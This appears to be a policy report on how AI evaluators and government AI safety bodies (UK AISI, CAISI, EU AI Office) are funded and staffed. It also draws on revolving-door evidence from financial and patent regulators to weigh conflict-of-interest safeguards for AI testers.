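Anthropic's stock market listing has made many people who worry about AI safety very rich. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* found a large charitable expense in the figures the company showed investors before it listed. Even a tiny part of this money would greatly increase the budgets of independent evaluators.

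Barnes wrote in 2025 that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now states that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR adopted the stricter rule before or during the period when those employees had the most to give, and it raised $71 million from other supporters in 2026.

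An evaluator funded by gifts of shares from an AI company's staff has a conflict of interest when it assesses that company. Suppose an Anthropic researcher promises an evaluator a fixed number of her shares each year, currently worth £1 million. If the evaluator publishes a damning report and the share price falls by a third, next year's gift also shrinks by a third, and she may be annoyed enough to cancel it. Selling the shares first and giving several years' money at once would solve most of that problem, but the evaluator would still know that its next large gift was likely to come from the same source.

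A pooled fund could put more distance between lab employees and evaluators. Employees would give to the fund without any say in how the money was spent, and independent managers would choose the evaluators. METR already accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, but does not explain on its donation page how it treats lab employees' contributions to those funds. The page also refers only to "employees", so it is unclear how METR treats donations from former staff who still hold millions of dollars in shares.

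It is hard for evaluators to avoid every indirect financial tie to AI companies. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold in 2024. Such a tie is a much weaker conflict of interest than a gift from an Anthropic manager, but an evaluator that refused money from anyone with a stake in AI would have few rich donors left.

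Money from the company itself is a clearer case. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. At the company's valuation when it listed, those shares would be worth about $75 billion, roughly a thousand times what METR raised in six months. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so an evaluator that relied on its grants would depend financially on the company it was checking. Anthropic's own test of independence rules that out.

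Some of Anthropic's former allies may not want its employees' money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. An evaluator that took large gifts from Anthropic's staff could lose the trust of people on the other side of that split, even if the gifts didn't influence its reports.

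## How government AI bodies hire, and how many people they have

Government bodies don't depend on gifts from lab employees, but they have to hire under civil-service rules. UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office all pay far less than the frontier labs, so low pay can't explain most of the difference in how well they recruit. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while the EU AI Office has about 40 people in the unit that tests models. CAISSI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's funding and has had no permanent director since July 2026.

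| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to start with |
| Total staff | About 200 | No reliable public count | More than 140 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No reliable public count | Most of the 40 or so in the AI Safety unit, plus some elsewhere |
| Top of the usual technical pay range | £145,000 | $197,200 | About $120,000, lightly taxed |
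| Who can take a technical job | Almost any nationality | US citizens, with few exceptions | EU citizens |
| Usual contract for new specialists | Civil-service post | Civil-service post | One year, renewable up to six |

### Budgets and headcounts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 advert for one of its two top jobs, puts the total at about 200 and the technical staff at over 100, so the technical team grew only slightly. The total may be lower because the institute lost support staff, or because the earlier figure included people the later one left out, such as staff on loan.

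These totals don't show turnover. If the technical team grew by ten, ten people might have joined and nobody left, or 40 might have joined and 30 left. UK AISI has not published a turnover rate, which would be one of the best measures of how much harm the pay gap does.

ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the institute's, which suggests the institute has about $80 million (£60 million) a year. That is about £300,000 for each of its 200 staff, or about twice its highest technical salary. The institute also has to fund computing and outside research. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

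CAISSI could not hire a team of that size with its $10 million allocation. If every employee earned $197,200, the General Schedule ceiling, and benefits added 30%, the money would pay for 39 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre may borrow people and equipment from other agencies, which would not show up in its allocation. METR raised about seven times the centre's allocation in six months.

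OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A lab might want this for good reasons, since a competent tester could catch dangers its own staff missed. It might also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to fine it.

The EU AI Office's staff numbers are confusing because reports count different groups. Just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. This is almost certainly the AI Safety unit, which the Commission calls CNECT A.3. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech news item, wrongly gives 36 as the total enforcement staff at European level.

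The whole office was about four times as large. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in June that the office employed more than 140 people. She said that over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times also put the unit at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Stan's slightly lower figure could come from an older count, or from one that left out trainees and staff on loan.

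A second unit, Regulation and Compliance, also enforces the AI Act. Together the two units had 71 staff in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The other half of the office includes people who promote AI research and innovation. A panel of 60 independent scientists who are not on staff also supports the office.

How large an increase the appeal for 160 staff by 2030 represents depends on which of these groups one counts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for 160 in an open letter. That would be a modest increase over the office's total of 140, but more than double the 71 people in the two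 enforcement units and roughly four times the staff of the AI Safety unit alone. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units.

The office took two years to reach its first staffing target. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By autumn 2025, it had just over 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In June 2026, Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140".

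*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people. These may be the roughly 40 posts listed in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which the Commission intends to fill during 2027 if the budget allows. If so, the new staff were not there when enforcement began. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

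The office's duties are growing too. A package of amendments to EU digital law makes it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office wanted 53 more people for these and related tasks. Some of the office's growth will therefore go to this new work rather than to testing frontier models.

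### How each body gets round its pay scale, or doesn't

UK AISI adds a technical allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary. The allowance is paid with the salary, and staff can spend it as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the top level, for a total of £145,000. The base can stay close to what other civil servants at that grade earn, so the department doesn't have to raise everyone's pay to hire a few AI researchers.

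The allowance also raises pay at junior levels, from a base of £35,720 to a total of £65,000 to £75,000. The British government has a separate pay framework for its digital and data specialists, but the institute excludes this research job from it because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI.

Under this method, staff may gain little from a civil service pay rise. The top-level package discussed earlier, from another of the institute's adverts, also totals £145,000 but has a base about £5,800 higher. If such a rise explains the higher base, the allowance fell by the same amount, and the researcher would gain about £1,700 a year in employer pension contributions but no extra salary. As long as the total stays at £145,000, inflation reduces its value each year.

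Because of the allowance, a senior researcher at the institute could earn more than its director, whose advertised salary range is £100,000 to £162,500. A government that wanted to raise technical pay much further would have to accept more cases like this or pay directors more as well.

CAISI's pay ceiling is $197,200, or about £149,000 at the exchange rate used earlier for Anthropic's costs, which is slightly higher than UK AISI's. NIST groups the federal grades into broad bands, which gives managers more freedom over starting salaries but does little to raise the ceiling. American labs may pay more than their London offices, so the same salary could still be harder to accept in the United States.

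The European Commission has less flexibility. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that its rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. Vacancies in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The top of that range is 37% below the top of UK AISI's, but the gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay little tax. A UK AISI researcher on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 ($117,000) after income tax and National Insurance. An EU specialist on $120,000 would keep $96,000, or 18% less, if deductions took a fifth.

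### How long it takes to hire someone

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the UK civil service, normally requires fair and open competition, in which a department advertises a job and appoints the best candidate on merit. In 2024, UK AISI told the commission that this process did not suit the people it wanted to hire. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying.

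The law lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. For UK AISI, the commission tried out "class approvals", which cover a type of job. These let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition if the jobs and the hiring process met the commission's conditions, which included technical and behavioural interviews. The institute had to report on how it used the approvals, and the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Once the commission was satisfied with the results, it raised the department's allowance of exceptions and offered the same approach to other organisations.

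Such exemptions can lead to favouritism. Technical AI safety is a small field where many people know each other, and managers who hire quickly may choose people they have already worked with. Interviews and publication reduce that risk, but they don't help a good candidate who never heard about the job.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chooses its staff carefully. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, its careers page, describes one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and two to four interviews for technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that it could act like a start-up within government because it was free from much of the usual bureaucracy.

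Hiring a federal employee in the United States took about 100 days on average in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Agencies can sometimes hire people with scarce skills faster, so CAISI's average may be shorter.

The EU process is the slowest of the three. Candidates for permanent EU posts normally have to pass a competitive examination run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). The European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that these competitions took more than a year on average and suited large intakes of generalists better than small numbers of specialists.

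The AI Office hires many specialists as contract agents, who take a shorter multiple-choice test instead of going through the full competition. A candidate for one of the 2027 posts had to register with EPSO and send the Commission a separate form by 8 September 2026. The Commission keeps the forms in a database and searches it when a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to take the test or attend an interview, but passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. Someone who applied on time could wait from a few months to well over a year.

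Good candidates often have other offers, so slow hiring can lose them even if the salary is higher. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told Transformer that some people had taken other jobs while they waited.

Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Six years is the general limit for contract staff across the EU institutions, although some agencies and delegations can offer permanent contracts, according to a separate vacancy notice (European Commission, 2026). The limit is a serious problem for the office, which could lose its most experienced investigators in the middle of a case, though it may not bother researchers who plan to return to a university.

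### Citizenship, clearance and location

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor visas. Non-technical staff must meet the narrower civil-service rules, which mostly limit jobs to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status in the UK.

Security vetting limits this openness for sensitive work, because it favours people who already live in the UK. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Some jobs at the institute need no vetting, but the research post with the £68,770 base salary requires it. An American who has worked at Google DeepMind in London for three years could probably take that post, but one who works at Anthropic in San Francisco probably could not, even with a visa.

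A 1976 executive order normally limits civil-service jobs at US agencies to American citizens. Many researchers at American labs were born abroad, so the rule excludes a lot of qualified people. Security clearance should be less of an obstacle, because CAISI's evaluations are unclassified.

The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens with a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. An Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify. Baneth also described an unwritten political wish for staff from across the 27 member states. According to Transformer, pressure for geographic balance slowed hiring and further reduced the pool of candidates.

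That pool was already small. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. Since Brexit, the AI Office has been unable to hire British researchers without EU citizenship, while UK AISI can still hire from the EU. At least two people left the office for UK AISI in 2025. One specialist, Friederike Grosse-Holz, moved from UK AISI to the office.

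The office has still attracted some strong technical staff. The first member of its AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller joined from Google. The salary and location therefore don't put off every good candidate, but a few well-known hires don't show how many others refused.

### Why Geoffrey Irving left industry

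Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining UK AISI in April 2024. He gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought that AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a lab's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He discussed the move with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

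Irving also felt uneasy about safety work at a lab because it helped the company develop AI faster as well as making AI safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he still found it a relief to work somewhere focused on safety.

The institute also gave him a lot of freedom. Before he joined, he asked what he would do if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He later spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

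Irving doesn't mention salary in his account, which fits the idea that some people will accept lower pay for work they value. But the institute published the account to encourage others to apply, so he was unlikely to dwell on the disadvantages. He had also worked in AI for ten years, and people with savings from industry can afford to take a government salary more easily than someone who has just finished a doctorate.

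### Departures and leadership

UK AISI's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. In June 2026, the institute advertised for a director and for a scientific leader of equal rank (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

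The institute therefore lost several of its best-known technical leaders within a short time. There is no good evidence that they left because of pay. Leung's new positions include a part-time fellowship at Stanford, and Irving and Gal had both joined when the institute was young. Losing them matters more than losing the same number of other staff, because researchers often choose an employer to work with particular people.

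CAISI has been unstable since the federal job cuts of early 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left that February. Two weeks later, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people still on probation, which usually lasts the first year or two of a federal job. The institute had begun hiring only the year before, so its specialists were especially at risk of dismissal. NIST dismissed far fewer people than that in the first round of cuts, and there is no reliable public count of how many the institute lost.

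The threat of layoffs probably hurt recruitment even where people kept their jobs. A researcher might accept much lower pay for a secure government job with a public purpose, but after the cuts, CAISI could not credibly promise that security.

The Commerce Department hired a new director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That makes the resignation less alarming, but it also means the centre has lacked settled leadership since at least April. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in early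 November.

The White House was taking a larger role at the same time. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who leads science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

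There is a reasonable case for the move. CAISSI has no legal powers, so it needs someone more powerful to act on its findings. Officials who work in the White House can warn the president's advisers quickly. Supporters also told ABC News that the centre might become more prominent and get more money.

Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. A frontier lab on good terms with the president might hope that staff would soften an unwelcome test result. A lab out of favour might fear that they would make its results look worse, and become less willing to share its models.

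Publishing the results would help outsiders judge whether this was happening, but CAISSI has stopped making its reports public. In August, Congress began asking why. The October plan came too late to have caused the halt, though Kratsios and Cairncross already had a management role by then. ABC News contrasts the centre with the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

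The halt also makes CAISSI less attractive to researchers. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, which should be one of a public body's main advantages over a lab. Researchers who join CAISSI may earn a government salary and be no freer to publish than at a lab. UK AISI still advertises opportunities to publish.

In the EU, the problem has been slow appointments. Applications to become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the job of running the AI Safety unit were still vacant in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, another Oxford professor, as scientific adviser. He has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences from Berkeley, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.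 He is well qualified, but the office may have filled the post as long as 19 months after applications closed.

### How much of the difference is due to pay

CAISSI has recruited less well than UK AISI even though its pay ceiling is slightly higher, so salary is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences between the three bodies. CAISSI's budget and unstable leadership are much better explanations. If it doubled every salary without a larger budget, it could afford only half as many people.

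It is harder to tell which of UK AISI's advantages matters most. Within a few years it got a technical allowance, exemptions from open competition, the right to hire foreigners and a large budget, and it is based in a city with several AI labs. Any one of these might account for much of its success, or they might work only together. For example, a foreign researcher needs both a competitive offer and permission to take the job.

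Low pay makes it harder for the EU AI Office to hire, but higher salaries would not make Britons eligible or speed up job offers. The Commission could learn how much pay matters by recording how many candidates reject its offers, how many withdraw while they wait, and why. If most of those it loses withdraw before they receive an offer, faster hiring would probably help more than higher pay.

Pay may matter more for keeping staff at UK AISI than for filling its posts. In November 2026, its careers page listed no vacancies for researchers and only one technical job, for an engineer to run its workplace technology. The institute might have filled its posts, run short of money or paused hiring while its leadership changed. Even if it filled them, it may not have hired its first choices. Its staff gain experience with unreleased models from several labs, which makes them more valuable to those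 labs, while their government salary is capped at £145,000.

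## What happens when staff move between overseers and companies

A tester at UK AISI who wants to earn more will probably look first at the labs whose models she tests. This movement of staff between an overseer and the companies it oversees is called the revolving door. The prospect of a job at a lab might make her lenient towards it or make her work harder to impress it. Studies of other regulators have found both effects, in different jobs. There is no comparable study of AI overseers.

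### Rival predictions

The most common worry is that an official goes easy on a company and later gets a job there, which economists call a quid pro quo. This can happen without any agreement, as long as the official thinks a harsh report would hurt her chances of being hired.

The opposite argument is that companies hire former officials for their expertise, which gives ambitious officials good reason to learn the field thoroughly and build strong cases. For example, a tester who gets past a lab's safeguards in an afternoon shows the lab that she has skills worth hiring. A less flattering version, called regulatory schooling, is that officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

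Staff who come from companies may bring knowledge, loyalty to their old employer, or both.

| Prediction | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Officials go easy on future employers | Softer decisions for companies that later hire them, especially while those companies are recruiting |
| Officials try to prove their skill | Tougher work by people who later leave, above all for employers that need their expertise |
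| Officials favour complicated rules | More people joining and leaving the regulator when enforcement is intense |
| Former company staff bring knowledge | Better detection of faults at every company |
| Former company staff bring loyalty | Softer decisions for the old employer than for its rivals |

A former Anthropic researcher might find more flaws than her colleagues do in every lab's models and still describe Anthropic's more favorably than other labs'. The best test for favoritism therefore compares the same official's decisions about different companies. Comparing officials who leave with those who stay is less reliable, because those who leave may be more skilled.

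### Bond and Glode's model of who regulates

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a mathematical model of how people choose between working for a bank and regulating one. In the model, workers have either high or low skill, and skill helps equally in both jobs. A skilled banker is more likely to make a project succeed, and a skilled regulator is more likely to find out whether a banker has cheated.

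Banks compete for staff, so they pay each worker what he or she is expected to earn for them. Regulators can pay less because people get some other benefit from the job, such as a sense of public service. The least a regulator can pay is:

minimum pay = q × p − (Δ − φ)

Here q is the worker's chance of success, p is the profit from a successful project, Δ (delta) is the value the worker puts on being a regulator, and φ (phi) is what a banker can expect to gain by cheating.

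In the paper's example, p is 300, and q is 2/3 for high-skill workers and 1/3 for low-skill workers, so banks pay them 200 and 100 respectively. If Δ exceeds φ by 50, a regulator can hire them for 150 and 50. High-skill workers are twice as productive but cost the regulator three times as much, so it gets better value from low-skill workers. It hires high-skill workers only if it has money left after hiring all the low-skill ones.

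In a boom, regulators lose their high-skill workers first. Suppose there are 12 low-skill workers and the regulators' total budget is 1,500. Competition between agencies pushes low-skill pay up to 75, where both types of worker offer equal value for money. The 12 low-skill workers cost 900, and the remaining 600 pays for four high-skill workers. Then p rises from 300 to 450. Banks now offer high-skill workers 300, so regulators must pay them at least 250, and competition raises low-skill pay to 125. The 12 low-skill workers now use up the whole budget, all four high-skill workers leave, and the number of successful investigations falls by 40%.

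When regulators are fewer and less skilled, bankers are more likely to get away with cheating. This makes banking more attractive and regulators more expensive to hire, which can weaken regulation further.

In Bond and Glode's model, a bigger budget would not close the skill gap, because the regulator would spend the money on more of the cheaper staff. They consider this efficient, but their result depends on several less skilled people being able to do the work of one highly skilled person, which may be false for AI testing. If only an exceptional researcher can work out that an AI model is hiding an ability, hiring three ordinary testers instead would not uncover it.

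In a second version of the model, which follows people through their careers, working for a regulator makes young people more likely to become highly skilled. Those who become highly skilled can gain more by moving to a bank than the move costs them, so they leave in mid-career, while the others stay. The chance of a better job later helps attract recruits, so banning such moves would force the regulator to pay more or accept weaker candidates.

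Bond and Glode also suggest that successful bankers may move into public service late in their careers, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich. By the same reasoning, the labs' rising share prices could eventually bring overseers experienced recruits, even though they make younger staff harder to keep.

### Evidence from bank regulators, lawyers and patent examiners

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when the economy was doing well, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Better-educated staff also left sooner. About 88% of staff who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

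The researchers then counted severe enforcement actions, such as ending a bank's deposit insurance, in each state and year. When enforcement was harsh, more regulators left for the private sector, and the number joining the regulators rose by even more. This fits regulatory schooling better than a quid pro quo, because fewer regulators should have left in harsh periods if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. But statewide totals could easily hide favours by individual examiners, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge.

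deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied individual officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers treated a case as tougher if it brought in more damages, led to criminal proceedings or named the company's chief executive.

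SEC lawyers who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than the rest. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this work than in the cases of those who joined a firm with a typical amount of it. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely. The researchers tried to allow for ability, since abler lawyers may both win bigger cases and get better jobs. They found no similar toughness among lawyers who joined other kinds of law firm.

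The study also found some signs of favouritism. A few outcomes were weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined a firm with many former SEC staff. The study could not cover investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

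The same study has a little evidence on people who moved the other way. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues. The sample was small, though, and these lawyers had worked for law firms, not the companies on trial.

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked over a million patent applications to the law firms that filed them and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners later join such firms, and those who did had granted their future employer 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than another firm would have got.

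This study can rule out more alternative explanations than the other two. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a favoured firm. The researchers also compared each examiner's decisions about different firms, so an examiner who was generous to every firm would not create the effect.

Examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the examiner's eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old university, where they often went on to work, but those who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents granted to a future employer also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

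### Why the results differ between jobs

An SEC lawyer and a patent examiner impress future employers in different ways. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains from hiring a formidable opponent, and a tough SEC brings it more clients. A patent firm wants its clients to get patents, so an examiner who refuses them makes the firm's work harder, even though her refusals may show great skill.

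Examiners can also be generous without anyone but the firm noticing. Even junior examiners have a lot of discretion, because busy supervisors approve most of their decisions with little scrutiny. The examiner's name is on each letter, so the firm knows who was generous. SEC lawyers, by contrast, work on large cases that judges, journalists and opposing lawyers can follow.

An examiner can also be both lenient and skilled. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out in their summary for the Cato Institute that an examiner can write a sophisticated account of an application's weaknesses and still grant the patent. They also note that law firms value patent office experience for its own sake, so leniency may not be the main reason firms hire examiners.

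Investors seem to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial companies' share prices rose an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the companies announced hiring one. The rise could reflect expertise, influence or both. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), law professors Cox and Thomas called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

 

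AI testing resembles both jobs. Labs want people who can break their models, so a tester has good reason to find serious flaws. But she may also have to judge whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release, often in a report that outsiders never see. There are only a few frontier labs, and each can easily find out who wrote an unwelcome report. Her career hopes are therefore probably more likely to soften her conclusions than to stop her from finding problems.

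The pay gap is also much wider in AI. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a patent lawyer can start on as much as $160,000. If favouritism appears when a move roughly doubles someone's pay at best, it could well appear when a move raises it several times over.

### Moves between governments and AI labs

Several people have moved from labs to government testing bodies. Besides Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI recruited Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2024, the US institute that became CAISI appointed Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the research group that METR grew out of.

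The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director in April 2026, within days of selecting him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still completing the hiring process and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. It is unclear whether officials feared he would favour the company or simply disliked it. The centre lost a director with first-hand knowledge of how two frontier labs work.

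Others have gone from government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, within weeks of leaving. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic later that year. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

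The labs recruit former officials from both parties. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted at least two former Trump officials at Anthropic, one of them on its board, and at least three at OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, keeps a list of former Biden officials in the industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that companies hire them to win lax rules and lucrative contracts.

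A list of people who changed jobs does not by itself show bias. Companies would hire people who understand government whether they wanted favours or advice on following the rules. The lists also leave out officials who stayed in their jobs, and many of the people on them worked on policy and never tested a model. To detect bias, researchers would need to know who worked on each evaluation, what they concluded about each lab and where they went next. The patent study had that information for a million decisions. AI overseers have made far fewer decisions, and CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

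### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooling-off period, limits what officials can do for some time after they leave. Many restrict contact with former colleagues rather than employment. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could join a law firm straight away but could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes.

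A contact ban would barely inconvenience a tester who left to do research at a lab, so it would deter few candidates. But it would do little about the main danger, which is that she does a favour for the lab before leaving.

A ban on working for any lab for a year would weaken the incentive to do favours, but it would be much harder on her, because she would lose a year of lab pay and her skills would date quickly. An overseer could pay her salary while she waited, as some trading firms do, but she would still lose the difference between that salary and a lab's. If 15 senior testers left UK AISI in a year, paying them would cost about £188,000 each, or £2.8 million in total, which is nearly 5% of the institute's budget.

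The ban would be especially harsh for contract specialists at the EU AI Office, who have to leave within six years. EU staff already have to report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Candidates who expect to need work in industry afterwards might not apply.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for such bans, because they could not weigh the favouritism against the possible benefits. The prospect of a private job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder.

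### Recusal

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. US ethics rules normally keep new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, although an agency can make exceptions. Officials must also recuse themselves from matters affecting a company once they start looking for a job there.

Temporarily keeping staff off work that involves their former employer restricts a candidate much less than a long ban on changing jobs, but it can be hard on a small overseer. A recruit from Anthropic could not test Anthropic's models while her knowledge of them was most up to date. If half of a ten-person team had come from the same lab, only the other five could test that lab's next model. A director with a conflict of interest would have to hand over some of the centre's most important decisions.

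An overseer could limit the loss by letting the recruit explain how her old lab trains its models while someone else runs the tests and writes the conclusions. Recusal during a job search is harder to enforce because it relies on staff to admit that they want to leave, and someone who only hopes for an offer may have nothing to declare.

### Bans on owning shares

Shares create a conflict of interest that is easier to measure. If a tester owns £1 million of a lab's shares and her report cuts the price by 5%, she loses £50,000, about a third of UK AISI's top salary. A tester who owns shares in a rival lab has the opposite incentive, so a sensible ban on owning shares would cover every frontier lab.

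US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own investments, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Officials who have to sell these investments can often postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

That helps only people who can sell, and many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold shares they can't sell yet. Someone who wanted to join an overseer next month might be unable to comply with a ban on holding shares. An overseer could let such recruits start at once if they work only on matters their shares could not affect and sell when the restrictions end. Researchers on temporary postings are a harder case, because they may keep earning shares in the company they will return to.

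Rules for testers also do not cover some of the most influential people. David Sacks, a technology investor, advised Trump on AI as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who can keep private jobs. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks reached the 130-day limit on his service in March and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to ABC News, Trump has commissioned the council to report on the risks of AI.

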